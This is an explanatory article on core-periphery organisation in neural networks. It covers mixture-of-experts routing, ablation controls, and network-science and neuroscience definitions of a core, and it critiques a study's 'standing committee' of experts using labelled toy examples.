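# Core-periphery organisation in neural networks

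## What would it mean for a neural network to have a core and a periphery?

Core-periphery organisation is a proposed account of how a trained neural network divides up its work, in which a small, stable set of components, the core, takes part in nearly everything the network does, and the many remaining components, the periphery, matter only for particular kinds of input. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed it for a common type of language model in *The Illusion of Specialization*, after finding that the same few components were among the most used in almost every subject. They named this group the "standing committee". Whether the account is right, for those models or for others, depends a good deal on what "takes part in" means.

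### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same input in parallel make up a layer, and each layer's output feeds the next. Training sets the weights, but no one specifies what each neuron should do, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

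A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. After layer $\ell$ the stream is therefore a plain sum,

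$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the two components in layer $k$. The contribution $a_k$ comes from attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. The contribution $m_k$ comes from the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's stream separately and holds the neurons that most studies count. There are many of them: 14,336 in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta.

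A "unit" here is any part whose use an experimenter can measure separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, an expert (explained below) or a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons that represents a concept. The choice of unit matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the inner mechanisms of networks, notes that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Such a neuron will be active in many tasks, so it could be mistaken for a generalist when it really does a few narrow, unrelated jobs.

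### Dense layers and mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense model every token passes through the whole feed-forward block of every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that block with many parallel ones, the experts, and sends each token through only a few. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the procedure that most recent models share. A small component called the router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert. It selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into positive weights $s_e$. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

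$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} s_e \, \text{FFN}_e(h).$$

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into weights, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first two experts run, and some designs rescale their weights to add up to 1. The other two need no computation for that token, which is the appeal of the scheme. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) examines Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them at a time, with 8 of its 128 routed experts active.

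Command A+ also has one shared expert, which runs on every token without routing. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that shared experts capture common features, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. In that sense, a shared expert is a core by design. It is an open question whether another core forms among the routed experts without being designed.

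MoE models are convenient for studying this because the router assigns each token to particular experts and gives each of them a weight. An expert's routing mass is its share of the total weight over a body of text. In a dense model, every neuron computes something for every token, so the researcher has to decide what counts as use. One option is the size of the activation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, multiply the activation by the gradient of the model's prediction, which estimates how much the neuron influenced that prediction. These two measures may pick out different neurons.

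### Four claims in one

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a committee of experts that anchors reasoning and syntax, and peripheral experts "recruited on demand" for specialised knowledge. This description contains four claims: the same units recur across tasks (reuse), those units do most of the computation (concentration), removing them harms every task (necessity), and the other units serve particular tasks (recruitment).

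Each of these properties can hold without the others. If every unit contributes a little to every task, there is reuse without concentration. There can also be concentration without reuse, when each task relies heavily on a few units of its own. If a few units are heavily used across tasks but have backups elsewhere in the network, reuse and concentration both hold but necessity does not. Necessity can hold alone when a unit has very low usage counts but removing it ruins the whole network's performance. Recruitment can occur in a network that has no core.

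Whether a network has a core and a periphery affects which parts an engineer can prune or edit without damaging the rest. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, shrinks MoE models by keeping the neurons that matter broadly and those that matter to one domain. This structure also affects how widely an explanation applies. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer that also serve questions about hours, months and weekdays. An explanation of those neurons therefore applies to several tasks, unlike an explanation of neurons that serve only one.

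### Ten units and three tasks

The invented numbers below illustrate the alternatives in a toy network. Each entry is the percentage of a task's total use that falls on one unit, so every row adds up to 100.

| Picture | Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core and periphery | A | 35 | 30 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 35 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
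| | C | 35 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate modules | A | 31 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Distributed and redundant | A | 13 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | B | 9 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | C | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

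With a core and periphery, units 1 and 2 account for 65% of the use in every task, and each task also relies on two units of its own. With separate modules, each task mostly uses its own three units. In the distributed network, every unit contributes to every task, and the small differences between units are almost meaningless.

The standard measure of reuse is the Jaccard overlap: the number of units that two sets share, divided by the number in either set,

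$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}.$$

If we list the three units each task uses most, the overlap between two tasks is the number of units on both lists divided by the number of distinct units across them. In the core-and-periphery network, task A has {1, 2, 3} and task B has {1, 2, 5}, which share two units out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. In the modular network, the tasks share no units, so the overlap is 0. In the distributed network, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share one unit out of five, so the overlap is 0.2.

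None of these figures means much without its value under random choice. Two sets of three, drawn at random from ten units, share no unit with probability 35/120, one unit with probability 63/120, two with 21/120 and all three with 1/120. The corresponding overlaps are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the average works out at 0.20, which is the distributed network's score. The random value climbs fast as the sets grow. For sets of six out of ten it is 0.44, and an overlap of 0.5, respectable for the top three, would then hardly be worth reporting. (Zhou and colleagues divide the shared units by the size of one set instead. On that version the random value is simply the fraction of units selected, here 0.3.)

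For concentration there is the share of use held by the top few units, and there is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If unit $i$ has use $x_i$ and there are $n$ units,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_i x_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all units are used equally and approaches 1 when one unit gets all the use (with ten units the maximum is 0.9). Wang, Xu and colleagues average each expert's use over the tasks before computing it. Averaging the core-and-periphery rows the same way gives 35, 30, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 1 and 1, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.52.

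| Measure | Core and periphery | Separate modules | Distributed and redundant | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap between tasks, top three units | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 (random choice) |
| Share of averaged use held by the top two units | 65% | 22% | 23% | 20% (even use) |
| Gini coefficient, use averaged over tasks | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 (even use) |
| Gini coefficient within one task | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0 (even use) |

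Within a single task, activity is spread about as unevenly in the modular network as in the core-and-periphery network. Averaged over tasks, it is spread almost as evenly in the modular network as in the distributed one, because different modules are active in different tasks. A study that reported only one of these measurements could easily mistake one kind of network for another.

### Removing units

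All of this describes a network running undisturbed, whereas necessity concerns what happens when part of the network is missing. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe this gap using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Statistics about observed behaviour are on the lowest rung, and they do not by themselves justify a conclusion about an intervention, which is on the next rung.

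The intervention is ablation, which means disabling chosen units and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Engmann and colleagues set an expert's output to zero at one token and record the change in loss, $\Delta L = L_{\text{ablated}} - L$, where the loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A positive change means the expert was helping. Salomone and colleagues instead set an expert's router score to minus infinity before the top-$k$ selection, so that the next-ranked expert takes its place. This probably disrupts the model less than zeroing an expert's output without replacing it, and that difference alone could lead two studies of the same model to disagree.

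Removing almost anything does some harm, so an ablation needs a matched random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen units. Salomone and colleagues draw about ten random sets and count an effect only if it exceeds the random sets' average by two standard deviations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies an image model, uses a stricter control. Its control disturbance has the same size and position as the one the ablation causes, and differs only in being unrelated to what the removed block computed.

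Selectivity is the degree to which an ablation harms its target task more than other tasks. Salomone and colleagues call a group of experts selective if ablating it harms every other task at most a third as much as the target. A module should pass this test but a core should fail it, and ablating the core should still do far more harm than the random control.

Suppose three networks share the core-and-periphery usage table above. The figures are again invented and give the percentage points of accuracy that each task loses.

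| Network | Units removed | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed core | 1 and 2 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| | 3 and 4 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| | Random pair from 3–10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spare core | 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| | 3 and 4 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| | Random pair from 3–10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Disguised module | 1 and 2 | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| | 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| | Random pair from 3–10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

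Only the network with the needed core satisfies all four claims. In the spare-core network, units 1 and 2 are just as busy, but removing them does no more harm than removing a random pair, although the specialists for task A are real. In the disguised module, the busiest units are active on every task, but only task A depends on them. Units 3 and 4 look like task A's specialists but are dispensable. Counting the tasks on which each unit is active would not distinguish these networks.

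Ablation has a limitation too. If removing the spare core has no effect, units 1 and 2 may never have contributed much, or other units may have compensated for the loss. Such compensation is called self-repair, and it does occur in transformers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers disabled the attention heads that supply a person's name, and a backup head partly took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available, and so its method removes the main components, then looks for weak ones that have become important. For the spare core, this would mean removing units 1 and 2 together with their suspected backups.

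The choice of unit can also make an ablation misleading. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares small networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For one pair of unrelated tasks, 74% of units specialised in one or the other when the networks used the softplus activation function, and removing those units did selective damage. With tanh, 30% of units specialised, and removing them caused so much collateral damage that the selective effect disappeared. As the title suggests, the tanh networks may still have modules, but these may lie along combinations of neurons, which removing individual neurons cannot isolate.

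The number of units removed at once also matters. Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. They then switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and removed members of the group in every combination. Removing any one neuron left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six in place, but removing one particular trio raised it to 2.20. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore have made all six look dispensable. Some groups are less redundant. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron was enough to raise the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

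## How do network scientists and neuroscientists define and test for a core?

Economists and sociologists wrote about cores and peripheries for decades without an agreed definition. *Models of core/periphery structures* (Borgatti and Everett, 2000) made the idea measurable, and many later methods build on it. A network is a set of nodes, such as people, with links between some pairs. In the paper's model, core nodes link densely to one another. Peripheral nodes link to some core nodes but not to each other.

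### Measuring the fit

Borgatti and Everett compare the real network with an ideal one, in which two nodes have a link whenever at least one of them belongs to the core:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ or } j \text{ is in the core} \\ 0 & \text{if both are in the periphery.} \end{cases}$$

Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link in the real network and 0 if they do not. The fit is the ordinary correlation between $A$ and $\Delta$ over all pairs of nodes, which for zeros and ones comes to

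$$r = \frac{\overline{A\Delta} - \bar{A}\,\bar{\Delta}}{\sqrt{\bar{A}(1-\bar{A})\,\bar{\Delta}(1-\bar{\Delta})}},$$

where a bar means the average over pairs.

Take six people. A, B and C all know each other, and each has one further friend: D, E and F respectively.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
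| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

There are 15 pairs and 6 links, so $\bar{A}$ is 0.4. If A, B and C are the core, 12 of the 15 pairs include a core member, so $\bar{\Delta}$ is 0.8. All 6 links are among those 12 pairs, so $\overline{A\Delta}$ is also 0.4. The fit is then (0.4 − 0.32)/√(0.24 × 0.16), or about 0.41.

The score of 0.41 is low for a network that looks like a textbook core, because only three of the nine core-periphery pairs have a link. A worse problem is that a core of A, B and F also scores 0.41, although F has no link to A or B. This happens because the ideal matrix treats links within the core and links from core to periphery alike, and every link in the network touches A, B or F.

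Borgatti and Everett recommend leaving the core-periphery pairs out of the correlation. With A, B and C as the core, the remaining pairs are three linked pairs inside the core and three unlinked pairs in the periphery, so the fit is a perfect 1. With A, B and F as the core, the fit is 0.45. On real data about citations among social-work journals, the change raised the best fit from 0.54 to 0.86.

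### Other definitions

A strict division into two groups is often too crude, so Borgatti and Everett also give each node a continuous coreness score $c_i$ and model the strength of the link between two nodes as the product $c_i c_j$. Coreness resembles centrality, the general name for measures of how important a node's position is. Core nodes are always central, but the most central nodes may be the hubs of separate groups with no links to each other, in which case they do not form a core.

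A k-core is the largest set of nodes in which each node has at least $k$ links to others in the set. Deleting every node with fewer than $k$ links, and repeating until no such nodes remain, leaves the k-core. For $k = 2$, the six-person network loses D, E and F and keeps the triangle. For $k = 3$, no nodes are left. Raising $k$ step by step removes the network in layers, with no single border between core and periphery.

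Block-model fitting assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. It then looks for the grouping that best explains the data, while requiring links to be most likely within the core, less likely between core and periphery, and least likely within the periphery. In the six-person network, the link frequencies are 1, 1/3 and 0 respectively.

These methods agree on the triangle but often disagree on real networks. In *A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks*, Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles (2020) ran the two-group method and the k-core method on 142 networks and found that the distance between the resulting divisions was typically about a third of the maximum possible. They attribute this to two ideas of what a core is, either a hub with spokes or a set of nested layers.

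The choice between a hub-and-spoke model and a layered model can change the conclusion. Gallagher and colleagues examined 74,214 Twitter accounts that took part in the first twelve hours of #MeToo, and asked how much of the hashtag's reach came from the periphery. The hub-and-spoke model described the network better. The best layered model greatly underestimated the peripheral accounts' contribution, so its estimate was off by as much as 63% relative to the hub-and-spoke model's.

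### Is the core just the nodes with the most links?

All these methods return a core from any network, including a random one. Borgatti and Everett knew that an ordinary significance test is not valid for a fit found by searching for the best division, just as it would not be valid to separate large numbers from small ones and then test whether the two groups' averages differ. They had no baseline for how good a fit chance alone would produce, and doubted that one baseline could suit every kind of network.

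*Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network* (Kojaku and Masuda, 2017) shows that a single core with a single periphery can never stand out when compared with the configuration model, a baseline that is standard elsewhere in network science. This model keeps each node's degree, or number of links, but otherwise places the links at random.

The proof is short. Let $L_{cc}$, $L_{cp}$ and $L_{pp}$ be the numbers of links within the core, between core and periphery, and within the periphery. A link within the core adds 2 to the core's total degree and a link to the periphery adds 1, so the total is $2L_{cc} + L_{cp}$. For the periphery it is $2L_{pp} + L_{cp}$. Randomisation leaves both totals unchanged. If $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomised networks, it follows that

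$$2\left(L_{cc} - \mathbb{E}[L_{cc}]\right) = -\left(L_{cp} - \mathbb{E}[L_{cp}]\right) = 2\left(L_{pp} - \mathbb{E}[L_{pp}]\right).$$

Any surplus of links within the core therefore comes with an equal surplus within the periphery. This rules out a core-periphery structure, which needs a surplus within the core and a shortage within the periphery.

The six-person network is an extreme case because its degrees alone determine the core. They are 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and if nobody can link to themselves or twice to the same person, the only possible arrangement is a triangle with one friend attached to each corner. In a much-studied network of 34 karate-club members, the standard method finds a core with 5 internal links, where the configuration model predicts about 13, and a periphery with 19, where it predicts 27. Both groups have fewer internal links than the members' degrees imply, and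 there are more links between the groups.

Kojaku and Masuda ran five earlier core-detection methods on 12 real networks and checked how well a node's degree alone predicted whether it was in the core. Most scores were above 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A core can have more internal links than the baseline predicts if the network contains something else, such as a second core. Adding two people who know only each other to the example lowers the number of links that the configuration model (in its usual form, which allows repeated links and links to oneself) predicts inside the triangle from 3.4 to 2.9, while the actual number is still 3. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) gives the general conditions: many links within the core, few between core and periphery, and a much larger network around them. The result therefore depends on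 where the researcher draws the boundary of the network.

Kojaku and Masuda generate 500 randomised networks with the original degrees, search each for cores, and accept a core in the real network only if it is significantly better than cores of the same size in the random networks. Searching the random networks in the same way also deals with the sorting problem. In a worldwide airport network, the method found 23 core-periphery pairs, mostly regional, and placed Munich in a periphery even though it had more connections than some core airports. The impossibility proof applies only to strict divisions, not to continuous coreness.

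*Statistical inference for core-periphery structures* (Yanchenko, Sengupta and Mukherjee, 2025) presents the most recent test and applies it to 13 real networks, using two baselines. All 13 had a significantly better fit than the weaker baseline, which keeps only the total number of links. The test also requires links to be significantly denser within the core than between core and periphery. They were denser in all 13 networks, but significantly so in only seven. Four of the seven still passed when the baseline took account of degrees, three of them by a margin of 0.002 or less. This need not contradict Kojaku and Masuda, because the fit measure counts every link that touches the core, so the surplus in those four networks probably lies mostly between core and periphery.

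Yanchenko and colleagues suggest that either genuine cores are fairly rare or the degree-based baseline is too strict. The second explanation has some merit. A node may be in the core because it has many links, in which case a baseline that keeps the degrees already includes the structure being tested for.

### The equivalent for a neural network

When researchers look for a core by counting which units a neural network uses, they have no links to count, so the closest equivalent to a unit's degree is its popularity, meaning its share of use across all tasks combined. Comparing the overlap between tasks with the overlap from choosing units at random (0.20 in the ten-unit example) corresponds to the weaker baseline of Yanchenko and colleagues. Almost any unevenness in use will raise the overlap above that baseline.

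A stricter comparison would keep each unit's popularity and shuffle which inputs belong to which task. In the core-and-periphery version of the ten-unit example, units 1 and 2 are far busier than the rest. After shuffling, the three most used units in any task would be 1, 2 and one of the others, so any two tasks would have an overlap of at least 0.5. The actual overlap was 0.5, so it shows only that two units are popular. Borgatti and Everett similarly remarked that when their own model fits, a single number for each node replaces the whole table of links.

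Units that are used across many tasks may still be important, but they may be widely used only because they process tokens that appear in every task. A unit that processes commas and common words, for example, will be active on both legal documents and chemistry papers. A study could test for this by giving every task the same mix of tokens and checking whether the same units are still the most widely used. Controlling for degree follows the same reasoning, since it tests whether a pattern remains once a simpler explanation is accounted for.

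### A stable core in the learning brain

Neuroscientists have also used the idea to describe how brain activity changes over time. In *Task-Based Core-Periphery Organization of Human Brain Dynamics* (2013), Bassett, Wymbs and colleagues studied 20 people who learned to type six sequences of ten key presses. The participants practised at home for at least 30 days over about six weeks. In each session they typed two of the sequences 64 times each, two 10 times each and two once each. The researchers scanned them with functional MRI before training and then about every two weeks, four times in all.

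Bassett and colleagues divided the brain into 112 regions and the scans into windows of two to three minutes. In each window, they measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, and sorted the regions into groups with similar activity. A region's flexibility is the number of times it changed group from one window to the next, divided by the number of times it could have. Averaged over participants, flexibility ranged from about 4% to 14%.

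For a baseline, they scrambled the identity of regions between successive windows, 100 times for each network. Nineteen regions changed group less often than expected from this baseline, and the researchers called them the temporal core. Most were primary sensory and motor areas, including visual ones. Twenty-five regions, mainly association areas that combine several kinds of information, changed more often and formed the temporal periphery. The other 68 were in between.

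They also scored each region for core membership, in something like Borgatti and Everett's sense, by how strongly it was connected to other well-connected regions within a single window. About 10% of regions belonged to this second core, and regions with high scores tended to have low flexibility.

The link to learning is weaker. Two statistics describing how flexibility varied across regions in the first scan each correlated at about −0.5 with a measure of learning over the next ten home sessions (both p = 0.03). The paper's interpretation is also inconsistent. In the results section, better learning is associated with a more pronounced core but a smoother transition to the periphery, while in the summary it is associated with a larger separation between the two. The sample of 20 participants is too small to firmly support either interpretation.

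Whether a region is labelled core or periphery depends on the criterion. Roy and Uddin (2021), in *Atypical core-periphery brain dynamics in autism*, put sensory and motor areas in the periphery because their activity changes on short timescales, and use "core" only for slower hub regions. *Scale-free dynamics of core-periphery topography* divides the cortex in much the same way. The areas that were central to the core during key-press training are peripheral by this definition.

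### A dedicated core for language

Another proposal holds that the language system has a core of regions dedicated to language and a periphery of general-purpose regions that become active when a task requires them. *Domain-general and domain-specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* supports this with a database of many earlier imaging studies. Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, was active together with a language-specific network in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. It was also active together with a second network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, during both language tasks and tasks unrelated to language.

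The second network largely overlaps with the multiple-demand network, a set of regions active during many kinds of difficult tasks. *Neuroplasticity of Language Networks in Aphasia* associates such regions with attention, working memory, cognitive control and fluid intelligence, and notes that healthy adults engage them when understanding or producing language takes effort. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* distinguished the two systems in individual brains, where a frontoparietal network responded to a heavier load on working memory whatever the material, but the language network did not.

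Campbell and Tyler (2018), in *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain*, argue that the general-purpose regions are not part of language processing. When people processed syntax with no task to perform, only the frontotemporal syntax system and the auditory network were active. The other networks became active once the experimenters added a task. On this view, the general-purpose regions help people perform the task, not process the sentence. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dedicated network, by contrast, responds to sentences regardless of the task.

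A stroke is a crude ablation. If general-purpose regions could do the work of the dedicated language regions, they should take over when a stroke damages the language network. But *Resting state correlates of picture description informativeness in left vs. right hemisphere* cites two meta-analyses that count against this. One found little evidence of such a takeover, and the other found that some general-purpose regions were less active in people with aphasia (language loss after brain damage) than in healthy people.

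For the brain's language system, "core" means almost the opposite of what it means in the hypothesis about artificial neural networks. The language system's core is specialised for language, while its periphery works for many domains. In artificial networks, the core is defined as whatever serves nearly every task. By that definition, the multiple-demand network would be the core and the language network would be a specialised module. A comparison with the brain's language system therefore needs to specify which of these two brain networks an artificial core is meant to resemble.

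### Connections and engagement

These examples use "core" in two senses. A structural core is defined by which nodes are connected to each other, as in Borgatti and Everett's model. A temporal core is defined by which nodes are always engaged while others are engaged only some of the time. Bassett and colleagues measured something slightly narrower, whether a region keeps interacting with the same regions, and inferred from it that the core stays engaged throughout the task. The structural and temporal cores largely coincided in their data, but the team had tested only one kind of motor task and expected other tasks to have other cores.

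Claims about cores in artificial networks use both the temporal and the structural sense of the term. The "standing committee" of experts described by Wang and colleagues is a core in the temporal sense, with text from different subjects in place of time. It cannot be a structural core within its layer, because experts in the same layer do not feed into one another. Work on an artificial counterpart to the brain's "synergistic core", a set of regions that carry information jointly, is closer to the structural sense.

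How often a component is active may not match how much later layers depend on its output. An expert could run on almost every token and write an output that later layers hardly use, while a neuron active on one token in a thousand could supply something that dozens of later units depend on.

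## Do mixture-of-experts models send most of their work to the same few experts?

The most direct evidence for a core in MoE models is the "standing committee", a group of experts that stays near the top across subjects. Most earlier studies had looked at experts one by one, but Wang and colleagues looked for such a group and found it, using a procedure they call CommitteeAudit. Their paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

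### How CommitteeAudit finds a committee

CommitteeAudit treats each layer separately, because experts in different layers are unrelated even when they have the same number. For each question $x$, it records the weight $G(x)_i$ that the router gives to every expert $i$ in the layer, including those it does not select. The weights add up to 1. Their average over all the questions in a domain $\tau$ is the expert contribution index,

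$$c_{i,\tau} = \frac{1}{|D_\tau|} \sum_{x \in D_\tau} G(x)_i,$$

where $D_\tau$ is the set of questions. The averages for all the experts together form the domain's routing profile. Despite its name, the index measures the router's preference for an expert, not what the expert's output does to the model's answer.

The weights come only from the last token of each question. Wang and colleagues do not give their prompt format, so it is unclear what that token was. If every prompt ended in the same word, that word could account for some of the similarity between domains.

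The next step checks whether a domain has distinctive routing at all. Let $a(x)$ be the average distance between the weights for question $x$ and those for the other questions in its domain, and let $b(x)$ be the average distance to the questions in the nearest other domain. The silhouette score is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max(a(x), b(x))}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. For example, it is 0.33 when $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.15$, and it is negative when a question resembles another domain more than its own. A domain's score is the average over its questions, and only domains with a high enough score go on to the next step. In principle, this filter makes a shared committee harder to find, because domains with distinctive routing are the least likely to share experts. But the paper gives neither the cut-off nor the scores, and its appendix counts experts across all nine domains, so the filter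 may not have excluded any domains.

CommitteeAudit then ranks the experts in each domain by their contribution index. $R(i,\tau)$ is expert $i$'s rank in domain $\tau$, and every expert outside the top $k$ gets rank $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of experts the model selects per token. The share of domains in which an expert makes the top $k$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{\tau \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[R(i,\tau) \le k\right],$$

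where $T$ is the set of domains and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds. An expert is a candidate if $P_i$ is above 0.8, which with nine domains means at least eight of them.

The last step compares the candidates on two numbers, the mean of their ranks across domains and the variance of those ranks:

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(i,\tau)], \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\tau[R(i,\tau)].$$

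Lower values are better for both mean rank and variance. A candidate joins the committee unless another candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one, a rule known as Pareto selection. Suppose three candidates have mean ranks of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 and variances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The first joins because it has the best mean rank, and the second because it has the lowest variance. The third is excluded because the first is better on both measures, even though nearly every domain uses the third heavily.

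A committee can therefore be much smaller than the set of experts that all domains share. In the first layer of OLMoE, one of the models in the study, expert 49 ranks first in all nine domains, which gives it a mean rank of 1 and a rank variance of 0. No other expert can match both values, so expert 49 is the committee's only member, no matter how much the domains use the other experts.

### Overlap between domains

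Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to three fairly small open models: OLMoE-1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek-V2-Lite from DeepSeek, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and merged its 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, chemistry, humanities, and business and law. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and the other two models have none, so the comparison also tests whether a built-in core prevents another from forming.

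| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7 billion | 16 billion | 30 billion |
| MoE layers | 16 | 26 | 48 |
| Routed experts per layer | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Experts selected per token ($k$) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap between domains | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Overlap in the lowest layer | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Overlap expected from random lists | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
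| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Committee size | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| Committee's share of routing mass, range over layers | 14–44% | 20–71% | 14–67% |
| Committee's share, average over layers | 26% | 43% | 36% |

The random values and the average shares were calculated from the paper's figures. Two lists of eight experts overlap by 0.78 if they share seven and by 1 if they share all eight, so an average of 0.87 means that two domains typically differ by one expert or none. Even in Qwen3's lowest layer, two domains shared five or six of the eight experts on average. The shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite made no visible difference.

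In layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, experts 28, 43 and 54 were in the top six for all nine domains and formed the committee. The remaining places varied by domain. Expert 47 made the list in seven domains, expert 16 in six, expert 62 in five, experts 8 and 35 in three each, and expert 1 in only one. In layer 3, all nine domains had the same top six, and four of them met the Pareto rule for the committee.

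This is good evidence for reuse, at least at the last token, and other teams have found something similar. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three other MoE models on MMLU, school mathematics problems and the emotions in television dialogue. Experts with no strong preference for any of these domains accounted for most activations. But they call an expert general if it is used roughly evenly across domains, so a lightly used expert can qualify, and the result does not show that general experts are few. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that the deeper layers of five models activate almost identical experts for unrelated inputs, but they attribute this to the similarity of the vectors that reach the router.

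### How much of the routing mass the committees hold

Wang and colleagues report on nine layers in the main text, three per model, and find committees of two to five experts that together receive about 30% to 70% of the routing mass. The most concentrated committee is in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of the 64 routed experts receive 70.5%. On average, a member of that committee receives about 36 times as much weight as an expert outside it.

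The full tables in the appendix show weaker concentration. Of the 90 layers in the three models, 21 have a committee of one expert, and those committees hold between 14% and 24% of the routing mass. The committee holds more than half the mass in only 15 layers, ten in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five in Qwen3 and none in OLMoE. The abstract's claim that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass" is therefore wrong for most layers. Still, committee members everywhere receive at least ten times as much weight as the average non-member. The committees' shares may also understate how concentrated routing is, because the Pareto rule leaves out heavily used experts that are slightly worse than another expert on both rank and variance.

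The Gini coefficients of 0.90 to 0.95 are less impressive than they look, because a layer that split its weight evenly among 8 of 128 experts and gave the rest none would have a coefficient of 0.94.

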